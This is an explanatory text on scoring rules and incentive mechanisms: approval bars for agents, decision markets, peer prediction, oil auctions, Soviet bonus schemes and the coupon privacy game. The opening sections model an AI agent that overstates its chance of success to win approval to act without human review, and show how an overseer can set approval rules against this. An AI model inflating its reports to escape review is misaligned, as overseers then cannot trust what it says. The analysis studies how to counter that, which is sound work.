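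Lovén and Tarkoma study this problem for a decision maker who can't change the score or make a payment of his own. In their model, an agent wants permission to carry out a plan and privately knows the plan's chance of success, p. The agent might be an AI system that asks to act without human review. It reports r, earns β times a proper score, and values approval at γ. Before the agent reports, the decision maker announces q(r), the probability that he will approve a report of r.

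Suppose the decision maker gains $60 if an approved plan succeeds, loses $40 if it fails, and gets nothing if he refuses it. If he believes a plan will succeed with probability p, his average payoff in dollars from approving it is 60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40, so he breaks even at p = 0.4. He would like to approve every plan above 0.4 and none below. In general, the break-even probability is the difference between his payoffs from refusal and failure, divided by the difference between his payoffs from success and failure.

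### Why the best rule causes misreporting

A decision maker can't reliably approve good plans and refuse bad ones if the chance of approval rises linearly with the report. Suppose the agent is paid by the $100 Brier score, approval is worth $9 to it, and the chance of approval equals its report. Nearly every agent then overstates its probability by 0.045. An agent that believes the probability is 0.3 has a 34.5% chance of getting a bad plan approved, and one that believes it is 0.8 has a 15.5% chance of having a good plan refused.

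No other straight line sorts the plans perfectly either. If some report below 0.4 brings a chance of approval, an agent with exactly that belief can report it honestly without lowering its expected score. It might prefer a different report, but only one that also brings a chance of approval. Perfect sorting therefore requires a zero chance of approval for every report below 0.4. A straight line that is zero for all those reports is zero for every other report too, so no plan would be approved.

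The decision maker causes some agents to misreport by using their reports well. The chance of approval bends or jumps as the report changes under the rule that sorts agents best, and this gives some of them a reason to misreport. Only a rule that gives every report the same chance of approval would keep all agents honest, and that rule would not sort them at all.

### The reserve report

The right bar is the report at which pretending costs an agent at the break-even belief exactly what approval is worth. Lovén and Tarkoma call this the reserve report, r₀. If the break-even belief is p₀, it solves

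D(p₀,r₀) = γ/β.

In the example, the prize-to-score ratio γ/β is 9/100 = 0.09, so (r₀ − 0.4)² = 0.09 and r₀ = 0.7. The decision maker approves any report of 0.7 or more and refuses the rest.

| Belief | Cost of reporting 0.7 | Best report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $16.00 | 0.30 | Refuse |
| 0.39 | $9.61 | 0.39 | Refuse |
| 0.41 | $8.41 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 0.60 | $1.00 | 0.70 | Approve |
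| 0.80 | No need to lie | 0.80 | Approve |

With the bar at 0.7, every agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7, and the decision maker makes the right decision in every case. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, he earns $18 per request on average, as much as he would if he knew the agents' true beliefs. With the bar at 0.4, agents with beliefs as low as 0.1 would exaggerate to get approved, and he would earn $13.50. Compensation payments that charged the agent $9 for each approval would make its reports honest, but they couldn't raise his average earnings above $18.

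The approval bar depends only on the break-even belief, the score and the prize-to-score ratio, not on how common good plans are. By contrast, an auctioneer who sets a reserve price by Myerson's method needs to know how buyers' values are distributed, and sometimes turns away a buyer who values the object more than the auctioneer does.

The right reserve report depends on the scoring rule. With a $100 logarithmic score and the same $9 prize, it is about 0.61. A decision maker who kept the Brier bar of 0.7 would refuse good plans from agents with beliefs between 0.4 and about 0.5, because reporting 0.7 would reduce those agents' expected logarithmic score by more than the $9 prize.

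There may also be no reserve report. Under the $100 Brier score, an agent at the break-even belief of 0.4 gives up at most $36, by reporting 1. If approval is worth $49 to agents, those with beliefs down to 0.3 will report 1 to get it. Lovén and Tarkoma's remedy is to approve reports of 1 only 36/49 of the time, about 73%, and reject all other reports. The chance of approval is then worth $36, so only agents with beliefs above 0.4 report 1 to get it. Lovén and Tarkoma leave open whether this beats every rule that lets some bad plans through. In this example it does not, because approving every report of 1 earns the decision maker $17.50 on average, compared with about $13.20 under their remedy.

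### How steep the rule must be

A sharp approval threshold can be hard to apply. A review panel may be unable to treat reports of 0.69 and 0.70 completely differently, in which case the chance of approval rises gradually with the report. A gradual rule can still sort perfectly if the chance of approval rises fast enough.

For a report r between 0.4 and 0.7, the chance of approval can't exceed (r − 0.4)²/0.09, since otherwise an agent just below 0.4 would gain by lying. The chance must reach 1 at a report of 0.7, because agents just above 0.4 should get certain approval and won't report much above 0.7 to get it, as that would cost them more than $9.

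An agent at the break-even belief loses $0.59 by raising its report from 0.69 to 0.70. Approval is worth $9, so the step is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of approval by at least about 6.6 percentage points. As the steps get smaller, the required rate approaches 0.6/0.09 = 20/3, or 6.67 percentage points for each 0.01, which Lovén and Tarkoma call the critical slope. A rule that keeps the chance of approval at zero up to a report of 0.55 and then raises it in a straight line to 1 at 0.7 has exactly this slope, and it sorts the plans as well as the sharp bar does.

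Under the Brier score, the critical slope is 2 divided by the largest exaggeration. The largest exaggeration here is 0.3, so the critical slope is about 6.7. Making the score nine times as large would cut the largest exaggeration to 0.1 but raise the critical slope to 20. A decision maker who wants reports closer to the truth must therefore distinguish more finely between them.

The rule also needs a sharp corner at the top. If it levels off smoothly, an agent can improve its score by reporting slightly below 0.7, with almost no loss in its chance of approval. The harm is small. When Lovén and Tarkoma round off the corner over a width of 0.02, every good plan still has at least a 98.6% chance of approval, and the bad plans that are approved all lie within about 0.0055 of the break-even belief.

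A rule that is only slightly too shallow also does little harm. Suppose the slope can't exceed 6, which is 10% below the critical slope. The most generous rule that still refuses every bad plan has an 81% chance of approving a plan just above 0.4, and it always approves a plan above about 0.43. If beliefs are spread evenly, this costs the decision maker about a third of a cent per request. The cost rises to 2.7 cents at 20% below the critical slope and to 63 cents at half the critical slope.

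Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall when the shortfall is small. A shallower rule affects a wider band of plans above 0.4, takes more approval away from each, and reaches more valuable plans. Each effect is roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the loss is their product. Other rules with the same slope might do somewhat better, but in this example none can cut the loss by more than a factor of about four when the shortfall is small.

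### What can go wrong with the bar

The decision maker has to know how much the agent cares about approval. Suppose it is really worth $16, so the ratio is 0.16. With the bar at 0.7, agents with beliefs as low as 0.3 now gain by exaggerating, and the decision maker approves plans with a 30% to 40% chance of success. This costs him 50 cents per request on average, and he should have set the bar at 0.8. If approval is worth only $4, agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.5 don't bother to exaggerate, and he loses the same amount by refusing their good plans.

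These losses are modest because the mistakes involve plans near the break-even belief. But if some agents value approval at $9 and others at $16, no single bar is right for all of them. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that in AI oversight the ratio comes from the agent's training, so an overseer may have only an estimate of it. A developer who sets both rewards can choose the ratio.

The reports also mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities. If beliefs are spread evenly, 30% of agents report 0.7, though their average chance of success is only 0.55. An insurer that pays $100 when a plan fails might charge each of these agents $30, but it would pay out an average of $45 per agent. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a clinician who reads a triage score that is also used to authorise something else. Averaging several agents' reports doesn't help, since they all err in the same direction.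 The method suits a report that is used only to decide the approval.

### Lying costs without a fixed rule

The decision maker also has to commit to the bar of 0.7. If he instead does what looks best after each report, he may end up with a worse bar. Suppose everyone expects him to approve reports of 0.6 or more. Agents with beliefs from 0.3 to 0.6 then all report 0.6. If their beliefs are spread evenly, the average is 0.45, so he does better by approving them all than by refusing them all, even though a third of their plans are bad. As long as he takes any lower report as a sign of a bad plan, nobody has a reason to behave differently.

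*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a receiver who does not commit in advance to how it will respond to a report. The sender knows its type, a number between 0 and 1, and reports a type. Lying lowers the sender's payoff by an amount that rises ever faster with the size of the lie, such as k times its square. The expected Brier loss from lying has this form, with β in place of k. Kartik mentions the risk of an audit, the effort of falsifying accounts and a dislike of lying as other reasons for such a loss.

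Suppose the two have the same preferences as in Krishna and Morgan's example, so that the sender wants the action to be higher than its type by b. If each type t makes a different claim μ(t), the receiver can work out the type from the claim. A slightly higher claim makes the sender look like a slightly higher type, which is worth 2b per unit of type to it, and the larger lie costs 2k(μ(t) − t)μ′(t). The sender is content with its claim when these are equal:

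(μ(t) − t)μ′(t) = b/k.

With b = 0.1 and k = 1, the lowest type tells the truth, and the exaggeration quickly approaches 0.1 as the type rises. A sender of type 0.5 claims about 0.6, and the receiver subtracts 0.1 and acts on 0.5. The exaggeration gains the sender nothing, but the sender would do worse by stopping, because the receiver would take an honest claim of 0.5 to mean 0.4.

Types near the top of the scale run out of room to exaggerate. In one equilibrium of this example, every type above about 0.86 claims to be 1, so the receiver can't tell them apart. Kartik shows that some pooling at the top is unavoidable however large the penalty for lying, although claims approach the truth as k grows. When k is close to zero, a large share of types pool and make extreme claims. Kartik et al. (2007) find that if types have no upper limit, the receiver can learn every type exactly, however small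 the penalty for lying.

Kartik's example is a stock analyst at a bank that does business with the companies the analyst covers. The bank gains from optimistic recommendations, but an analyst who lies risks losing pay and a reputation for accuracy. Clients who understand this discount the recommendations, so inflated ratings need not fool them on average.

### When nobody can score the forecast for a rejected option

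Lovén and Tarkoma's agent earns its score whether or not the decision maker approves the plan, but in practice nobody may learn whether a rejected plan would have worked. Suppose instead that the agent pays the $100 Brier penalty only if its plan goes ahead. An agent that gives its plan a 0.8 chance of working then expects to lose $16 on an honest report and gain $9 from approval, so it prefers a refusal. Only agents that put the chance at 0.9 or higher would seek approval.

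This difficulty arises even when the expert doesn't care what the decision maker does. Suppose a company will carry out whichever of two projects she reports as more likely to succeed, and will score her only on that project. She believes project A has a 60% chance of success and project B a 10% chance. If she reports honestly, the company chooses A and her expected Brier loss is 0.24. If she reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the company chooses B and her expected loss is 0.09. She does better by steering the company into a project that has a 90% chance of failing, because its outcome is easier to predict.

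Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem with the "choose the highest" rule in 2010 and found a payment that solves it for a single expert. She receives 2r − r² if the chosen project succeeds and −r² if it fails, where r is her report for that project. Damani and colleagues used the same formula as a reward to train language models. If she believes the chosen project will succeed with probability p and reports honestly, she expects to earn p². She would expect 0.36 from A and 0.01 from B, so she wants the company to choose A.

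She still has no reason to be careful about B, because any figure below 0.6 leaves A in first place and nobody will check it. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, call such a payment quasi-strictly proper, since it gives a strict incentive for honesty only about options that the decision maker might choose. They identify every proper payment for any decision rule. The expert's expected payment must be a convex function of all her forecasts, and it can't vary with the forecast for an option that has no chance of being chosen. Frongillo and Kash derive this result from the tangent argument behind ordinary scoring rules.

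### Giving every option a chance

The payment for a single expert doesn't work in a decision market, where several traders revise the forecasts in turn. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999. In his design, traders bet on how each option would turn out, and the organiser cancels bets on the options the decision maker doesn't choose. Each trader earns the difference between their forecast's score and the previous forecast's score.

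In the solar and wind example, an expert who honestly lowers the estimate of solar's chance from 2/3 to 1/3 earns nothing, because the company then chooses wind, which has a chance of 2/5. Under the new payment, she can still earn 1/9 of a point on average by falsely reporting that wind has no chance, because the company then chooses solar and scores her correction to the solar estimate.

Chen and colleagues show that a market can restore honesty for a trader who considers only the payment for her current forecast. The decision maker must give every option some chance of selection, whatever the final forecasts are, and divide the score by the chance that the chosen option had. If option a has a chance R(a) and its forecast has an expected score s(a), the trader expects

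Σ R(a) × s(a)/R(a) = Σ s(a).

The chances cancel out, so the forecaster expects the same payment as if the company tried every option and scored every forecast. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to those less likely to be chosen, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

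Suppose the company chooses the worse-looking project 10% of the time. Honestly correcting the solar forecast now earns the expert 1/9 of a point on average, because the company multiplies her score by ten when it chooses solar. Lying about wind used to benefit her, but it now lowers her expected score by 0.16.

The company must sometimes carry out a project it believes is worse, not just threaten to. If a profitable project earns $1 million and an unprofitable one earns nothing, choosing solar 10% of the time costs about $6,700 on average. Cutting the chance to 1% reduces the cost to about $670, but the company must then multiply the score for solar by 100, which makes the expert's pay vary far more.

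Traders may also doubt that the company will really choose at random. Once the forecasts are in, the company would rather choose the better project, and traders who expect this lose their incentive to be honest. The company doesn't have to fix the chances in advance, as long as traders trust that every project has some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues also left open how to run such a market by trading securities, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) later supplied a design.

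### Asking for a recommendation

A company that doesn't want to choose at random can ask one expert which option is best and pay her a share of the profit. She then wants the most profitable option too, so the company can follow her advice every time.

The company would benefit from learning more from its adviser, such as how risky the recommended option is. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, prove that the company can give her a strict incentive to reveal the option's expected value to the company, but nothing else about its outcome. Suppose one project is sure to earn $50 and another is equally likely to earn $0 or $100. If the company pays her more on average for recommending the predictable project, she will still recommend it when the risky one is worth slightly more. So honest advice on two projects with the same expected value must earn her the same amount on average,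 and she loses nothing by describing one as though it were the other.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every payment that keeps the recommendation honest amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose the project will be worth between 0 and 1, and the price of a share rises steadily from 0 for the first sliver to 1 for the last. An expert who expects a value of 0.6 buys until the price reaches 0.6, so the amount she buys reveals her estimate. She pays 0.18 in total for shares she expects to be worth 0.36. If the project can only succeed or fail, her net payoff is half of Othman and Sandholm's payment. The expected value is then the probability of success, so her purchase reveals her full forecast for the recommended project.

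If the company consults several experts, it must not let anyone sell shares short. A short seller profits when the project does badly, so they would gain from steering the company towards a bad one. In an ordinary prediction market, by contrast, pessimistic traders correct a price that is too high by selling short.

A share in the profit keeps an expert honest only if it is large enough to outweigh her outside interests. In the solar and wind example, wind is worth about $67,000 more on average. An expert with a 1% share gains only about $670 by recommending it, so a solar firm could change her advice with a $1,000 bribe. The company would have to give her a share of more than 1.5% to outweigh that bribe.

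## Can scoring rules make people honest in auctions and budget processes?

In the cases so far, the score came first and some other payoff interfered with it. Auctioneers and finance directors instead start with a process that gives people reasons to lie, and they could add a score to make lying unprofitable. But a score needs an outcome to compare each report with, which can be hard to find. For example, nobody else will observe the result of a driller's private test of an oil field. If other drillers have tested the same field, though, their reports can take the place of the outcome.

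### Scoring one report against another

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) apply this idea to product reviews and call it peer prediction. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Customers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a poor one. A customer therefore puts the chance that the next customer will have a good experience at 71% if her own was good and 54% if it was bad.

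Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other would not make them honest here. Even a disappointed customer thinks the next customer will probably be satisfied, so she would say she was satisfied too.

The review site treats a reviewer's report as a forecast of the next review. If she reports a good experience, the site enters a 0.71 probability that the next review will be good, and if she reports a bad one, it enters 0.54. It then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. As long as she expects the next reviewer to be honest, her best report is the honest one, because it enters the probability she believes.

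Under the Brier score, a false review lowers her expected score by (0.71 − 0.54)², or about 0.031. If she is a friend of the seller and would get $5 worth of satisfaction from praising a product she disliked, paying her $162 per point is enough to cancel that. Miller and colleagues recommend scaling up the score to deal with such conflicts of interest, but warn that this may also lead reviewers to put in more effort than their reviews are worth.

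Johnson, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1990), in *Efficiency Despite Mutually Payoff-Relevant Private Information*, turned this into a general method for agents with finitely many types. As with a forecaster who can hold only a few beliefs, giving the score enough weight makes lying unprofitable. The method works whenever different types have different beliefs about the information used to score them, even if the differences are slight.

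The scores needn't cost the organiser anything if there are at least three agents. If Ann's score depends only on her report and Bob's, Carol can pay it. Carol's report doesn't affect the amount, so paying it doesn't change her incentives.

### An auction for an oil field

In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is optimal when each bidder knows what the object is worth to her. It may not be optimal when one bidder's information affects what the object is worth to the others.

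McLean and Postlewaite (2003), in *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions*, illustrate the problem with three drillers competing for an oil field. Suppose, for example, that the field is equally likely to hold $10 million or $20 million worth of oil. Each driller knows her own drilling costs and runs a private test that is right 90% of the time. The auctioneer asks the drillers for their test results and costs, and uses the three results to estimate the value of the oil. The field goes to the driller for whom it is worth the most, at a price equal to its value to the runner-up.

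Ann's costs are so low that she will win whatever the tests show. If her test was favourable, she can report an unfavourable result to reduce the estimated value of the oil and therefore the price she pays. Her lie saves her $8 million when the other two tests disagree, because it lowers the estimated chance of the larger amount from 90% to 10%, and just under $1 million when they agree. On average, it saves her $2.25 million.

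McLean and Postlewaite add a reward for reporting the same result as the majority. Ann has a 91% chance of being in the majority if she tells the truth and a 27% chance if she lies, so a reward of about $3.5 million is enough to keep her honest. The amount depends heavily on how accurate the tests are.

| Accuracy of each test | Ann's average gain from lying | Fall in her chance of being in the majority | Reward needed |
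|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $0.2 million | 0.04 percentage points | $500 million |
| 60% | $1.85 million | 4 points | $46 million |
| 90% | $2.25 million | 64 points | $3.5 million |
| 99% | $0.29 million | 96 points | $0.3 million |

When the tests are 99% accurate, the other two people's reports nearly always settle the question, so Ann's report rarely matters. She also knows that a lie will almost certainly put her in the minority. When the tests are 51% accurate, her report again has little effect on the estimate, but now she can infer almost nothing from her own result about what the others found. She is therefore nearly as likely to be in the majority if she lies as if she tells the truth.

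McLean and Postlewaite call the first quantity informational size. This is the smallest number ε such that, if the others are honest, an agent's lie has at most an ε probability of changing the estimated probabilities by more than ε in total. Ann's informational size is about 0.20 with tests that are 90% accurate and 0.02 with tests that are 99% accurate. The second quantity, the variability of beliefs, measures how much an agent's beliefs about the others' reports depend on her own information.

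By their theorem, for any limit on the rewards, however low, honest reporting is an equilibrium if every agent's informational size is small enough compared with the variability of her beliefs. The proof shows that an agent who lies in the auction gains at most three times the highest possible value of the object, multiplied by the largest informational size. It then adds a reward that makes lying cost more than this gain.

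In the general version, the reward is the spherical score, a strictly proper scoring rule. The score is the probability that an agent's report implies for what the others actually reported, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of everything they could have reported. It is never negative, so the bidders never pay it.

The idea came from *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2002), which applies it to trade in general. An earlier version (McLean and Postlewaite, 1999) gives an example with three sellers, each of whom has private evidence about whether their goods are valuable. Each seller gets $22 if the majority report that the goods are valuable and $6 otherwise, minus $1 if the seller is in the minority. A seller with bad news could gain $16 by lying if the lie tipped the majority, but if each seller's evidence is at least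 about 97% accurate, the chance of that is too small to justify risking the $1.

### What these payments require

Crémer and McLean had already shown, in 1985 and 1988, how a seller can use correlated information to take the bidders' entire profit. Suppose a bidder with a high value thinks there is a 71% chance that her rival's value is high too, while a bidder with a low value puts this chance at 54%. To stop high-value bidders from claiming to have low values, the seller attaches a bet to the low claim. Anyone who claims a low value pays $26.40 if the rival reports a high value and receives $30.50 if the rival reports a low one. An honest low-value bidder breaks even on average, but a high-value bidder who lies expects to lose $10. Because the bet costs honest bidders nothing on average, the seller can also charge an entry fee that takes all their expected profit.

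The bets can become very large. If the two beliefs were 51% and 50%, deterring the same $10 gain would take a bet that wins or loses $500. A bidder with only $100 couldn't pay if she lost, and one who disliked risk might refuse to enter the auction. McLean and Postlewaite's rewards avoid the problem of bidders being unable to pay, because bidders only ever receive them. They also rely on a weaker condition, that beliefs differ between types. But the seller has to pay the rewards, and the bidders keep some profit.

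Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest three ways to deal with risk aversion. If the organiser knows how the agents value money, he can adjust the payments to account for it. If he doesn't, he can pay in lottery tickets, so that a better score means a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. He can also score each agent against many others and pay the average, which removes much of the luck but not the risk that comes from not knowing how good the product is.

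The organiser also has to know what each type believes. The review site enters 0.54 for a disappointed customer, but she might put the chance that the next customer will be satisfied at 0.65, perhaps because her friends liked the product. That is closer to the 0.71 entered for a satisfied customer, so she does better by claiming to be satisfied. The site could estimate the probabilities from past ratings, but it can't know what each customer has heard.

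A score can't separate two types who have the same beliefs about everyone else. Zvika Neeman and Aviad Heifetz criticised this whole literature for assuming that an agent's beliefs reveal her preferences. In the oil auction, Ann learns nothing about the other tests from her drilling costs, so no score could elicit those costs. McLean and Postlewaite use the second-price rule to elicit the costs and use the reward only for the test results.

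When types vary continuously, scaling up the score makes reports only nearly honest. In *Mechanism design with multidimensional, continuous types and interdependent valuations* (2007), Miller, Pratt and colleagues prove that a large enough score gives an equilibrium in which every report is as close to the truth as the designer likes. They leave open whether any payments could make the reports exactly true.

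If people's private information is independent, one person's report can't be used to score another's. Border presents Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that a buyer and a seller with independent private values can't be sure of trading whenever the buyer values the good more, if both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, guaranteeing those trades would require an average subsidy of 1/6.

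Collusion is probably the hardest problem. Suppose all the customers agree to report good experiences. Each "good" review then counts as a forecast of 0.71 for something that is certain to happen. With a score weight of $162, each reviewer loses about $13, compared with an average of $36 if everyone is honest. Nobody gains by breaking the agreement, because a "bad" review would cost the reviewer about $35. The drillers could similarly agree to report unfavourable tests, so that they all get the reward and the winner gets the field at a low price.

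Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, show how to choose and adjust the score for reviews with two possible answers so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. They also describe an online experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. Participants only had to report a signal they were given, which took no effort, and nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium.

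A better safeguard is for the organiser to have some information of his own. If the auctioneer commissions his own test of the field and scores the drillers against it, they can't improve their scores by coordinating their lies. Miller and colleagues show that with a large enough score, every equilibrium is then nearly honest.

### The Soviet bonus scheme

Budgets raise the same problem, because managers who are asked what their divisions can achieve, and will be judged against their answers, have a reason to answer low. Martin Weitzman's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976) analysed a bonus scheme that Soviet planners designed to prevent this.

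The ministry first gives a factory a tentative target, and the manager then proposes a final one. Suppose he earns 3 roubles for each ton he adds to the tentative target. At the end of the year, he also earns 2 roubles for each ton produced above the final target, or loses 5 roubles for each ton below it.

If the tentative target is 100 tons and the manager knows that the factory can make 120, he does best by saying so.

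| Final target | Bonus for raising the target | Adjustment for output of 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 30 | +20 | 50 |
| 120 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 130 | 90 | −50 | 40 |

The scheme works whenever the rate for raising the target lies between the rate for exceeding it and the penalty for missing it.

If output is uncertain, raising the target by a ton earns the manager 1 rouble when the factory exceeds it and costs him 2 when it falls short. He therefore chooses a target that he has a one-third chance of missing. In effect, the bonus is a proper scoring rule for that point in his probability distribution. With a penalty of 4 roubles instead of 5, he would report his median forecast.

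### When the target also allocates resources

Weitzman's argument requires the report to affect only the bonus. Martin Loeb and Wesley Magat (1978), in *Success Indicators in the Soviet Union*, pointed out that planners also use such reports to decide which factories get materials and equipment. A manager may then exaggerate to get more of them.

Suppose the ministry has one new machine and two factories, each of which makes 100 tons without it. The machine would raise output to 110 tons at factory A and 115 at factory B. The ministry asks both managers what they could produce with the machine and gives it to whichever manager gives the higher figure. If both are honest, B gets the machine and A's manager earns no bonus. But if A's manager claims 116 tons, he gets the machine, earns 48 roubles for the higher target and loses 30 for missing it by 6 tons. He is 18 roubles better off, and the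 country produces 5 tons less than if B had received the machine.

B's manager could win the machine back by claiming 125 tons, a figure A's manager couldn't profitably beat. The machine would then be in the right place, but the plan would be 10 tons too high.

Loeb and Magat's remedy was a payment rule devised by Theodore Groves. The ministry bases each manager's pay on his own factory's actual output plus the output that the other manager said his factory would produce under the chosen allocation.

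| Claim by A's manager | Who gets the machine | A's actual output | B's reported output | Credit for A's manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (honest) | B | 100 | 115 | 215 |
| 116 | A | 110 | 100 | 210 |

If A's manager takes the machine, he now loses 5 tons of credit, exactly as much as the country loses in output. He wants the machine to go wherever it will produce the most, so he has no reason to mislead the ministry. This is true even if B's manager lies, because A's manager receives credit for whatever B reported. If he doesn't know what B will report, he also has a strict incentive to be accurate, since any error could send the machine to the wrong factory.

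The ministry can avoid crediting each manager with nearly all of the other factory's output by subtracting what that factory said it could make with first claim on the machine. The manager's own report can't change this amount. A's manager then gets credit for 215 − 115 = 100 tons and B's for 215 − 110 = 105 tons, which is B's actual output less the 10 extra tons that A could have made with the machine. This deduction works like the price in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

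A Groves payment doesn't prevent collusion. If A's manager agrees to say that the machine would add nothing, B's charge falls from 10 tons to zero and A loses nothing.

It can also fail if one manager knows something that affects the other's output. Suppose B's manager has learned that the machine is faster than the ministry thinks. If he reports this, the ministry will raise its estimate of what A could have made with the machine and charge him more, so he has the same reason to hide good news as Ann had in the oil auction. McLean and Postlewaite (2013), in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, use the same remedy. The ministry first asks everyone about the machine, rewards reports that fit with the others', and publishes the resulting estimate. It then collects the managers' plans and applies Groves payments. McLean and Postlewaite show that the total cost of the rewards can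 approach zero as the number of agents grows, because each agent's informational size falls faster than their number rises.

### When this year's report sets next year's target

A report can affect a manager's later pay even when it isn't used to allocate anything. Suppose the ministry uses this year's final target as next year's tentative one. A manager whose factory can make 120 tons a year earns 60 roubles in the first year by reporting honestly, but nothing in the second, because his tentative target is then already 120. If he instead proposes 100 tons in the first year and makes 120, he earns 40 roubles for exceeding the target. His tentative target for the second year is still 100, so he can then report honestly and earn another 60, for a total of 100 roubles over the two years instead of 60.

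Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good performance raises the target and the target rarely comes back down. If next year's tentative target were based on actual output, the manager would no longer gain by understating his plans, but he would have little reason to produce more. An extra planned ton would earn him 3 roubles this year and cost him 3 next year. If he discounts next year's money by a tenth, the extra ton would be worth only about 0.3 roubles to him.

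A ministry could avoid this by fixing tentative targets several years ahead, but it would have to resist raising them once it learned what a factory could do. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) studied planners who can't make that commitment, and found that productive firms may imitate unproductive ones to avoid harder terms later. The ministry could also base a factory's tentative target on the output of similar factories, which the factory's own manager can't influence.

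### Rationing claims across many decisions

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, found a way to get nearly honest reports without payments. Suppose two divisions share a machine, and head office has to decide which one gets it in each of the next 100 weeks. Each week, each division's need is equally likely to be urgent, when the machine is worth $10,000 to it, or ordinary, when it is worth $4,000. Head office wants to give the machine to a division with an urgent need, and to toss a coin if both or neither have one.

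If it decides each week separately, both divisions will always claim that their need is urgent. This claim raises a division's chance of getting the machine by 50 percentage points, whatever the other division says, so it is worth $5,000 in an urgent week and $2,000 in an ordinary one.

Head office can instead ask for all 100 reports at once and require each division to call exactly 50 weeks urgent. A division that calls an ordinary week urgent then has one fewer claim to use on other weeks. Moving a claim from an urgent week to an ordinary one costs the division $3,000, so it does best by reporting as truthfully as the quota allows.

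Some false reports are unavoidable under the ration, because a division won't have exactly 50 urgent weeks. Over 100 weeks, each division has to make about four false reports on average, or 4% of its reports. That share is about 19% over four weeks and about 0.4% over 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the same approach works for a wide range of collective decisions, and that the loss from private information approaches zero as the number of linked decisions grows.

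Unlike peer prediction, this works when the agents' information is independent. But head office has to know how often each need should arise. If 60 of a division's weeks are really urgent and its ration is 50, it has to call ten of them ordinary. The decisions also have to be similar and unrelated to one another, which is more plausible for weekly machine time than for a few large investments.

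## What happens when claiming a coupon reveals private information?

The Soviet manager held back because showing what his factory could do would bring a harder target the next year. A customer can have a similar reason to hide her tastes when someone offers her a gift. Suppose a car insurer offers every customer a free coupon for either an eyewear store or a car race. Customers with poor eyesight want the eyewear coupon and fast drivers want the race coupon, so the insurer can infer from the choice which risk it is covering and raise the premium.

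*Privacy Games* (Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan, 2014) uses this illustration to introduce the Coupon Game. A customer, B, has one of two types, and the insurer, A, knows only how common each type is. B asks for one of the two coupons, which is worth ρ to her if it matches her type and nothing if it doesn't. A sees the request and states a probability for each type. B then pays A according to a strictly proper scoring rule, so her payment rises with the probability A gave to her true type.

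The score can represent a customer's later dealings with the insurer, although no insurer actually collects one. Anyone who takes the best action given their belief earns a proper score, as the traveller's forecaster did. The model therefore covers later dealings in which the insurer does what is best for itself and gains what the customer loses. The model also assumes that both types of customer lose by being recognised. For example, a fast driver pays less if the insurer mistakes her for someone with poor eyesight.

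The scoring rule keeps only the insurer honest. The insurer's stated probability affects nothing except its score, so it states what it believes. The customer isn't making a forecast, and she pays for the insurer's accuracy, so she has a reason to ask for the wrong coupon. Unlike a bonus paid for the report itself, the penalty for an honest request depends on what the insurer infers from it, and therefore on how often other customers are honest.

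### How often customers ask for the coupon they want

Suppose the two types are equally common and each customer pays $100 × (1 − squared error). The error is 1 minus the probability the insurer gave to her true type. If customers ask for the matching coupon with probability m, the insurer gives probability m to the type that matches the request. An honest customer then pays $100 × (1 − (1 − m)²), and one who asks for the wrong coupon pays $100 × (1 − m²).

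| How often customers are honest | Payment after an honest request | Payment after a false request | Extra cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $0 |
| 60% | $84 | $64 | $20 |
| 75% | $93.75 | $43.75 | $50 |
| 100% | $100 | $0 | $100 |

With a $20 coupon, customers are honest 60% of the time in equilibrium. If they were honest more often, an honest request would cost more than the coupon is worth, so each customer would do better to lie, while if they were honest less often, each would do better to tell the truth. At 60%, lying and telling the truth are equally good, so a customer is willing to choose between them at random.

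The extra cost of honesty is $100 × (2m − 1). If we measure the coupon's value in units of $100, this equals the coupon's value when 2m − 1 = ρ, so

m = (1 + ρ)/2.

At ρ = 1, or $100, every customer asks for the coupon she wants and the insurer learns her type for certain.

Under the logarithmic score, the extra cost of honesty is ln m − ln(1 − m), and setting this equal to ρ gives

m/(1 − m) = e^ρ.

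The odds of an honest request are finite for any finite ρ, so customers always randomise. If everyone were honest, the insurer would give probability 0 to a liar's true type and owe her an infinite amount. (The logarithmic score is never positive, so the insurer pays the customer unless she also pays a flat fee, which wouldn't change her request.)

| Value of the coupon | Honest requests, squared error | Honest requests, logarithmic |
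|---|---|---|
| $20 | 60% | 55% |
| $50 | 75% | 62% |
| $100 | 100% | 73% |
| $200 | 100% | 88% |
| $500 | 100% | 99.3% |

Both results come from the condition ρ = G′(m), where G is the generator. This condition holds for any smooth strictly proper rule that treats the two types alike, as long as ρ is below G′(1), which is 1 for the squared-error payment and infinite for the logarithmic one.

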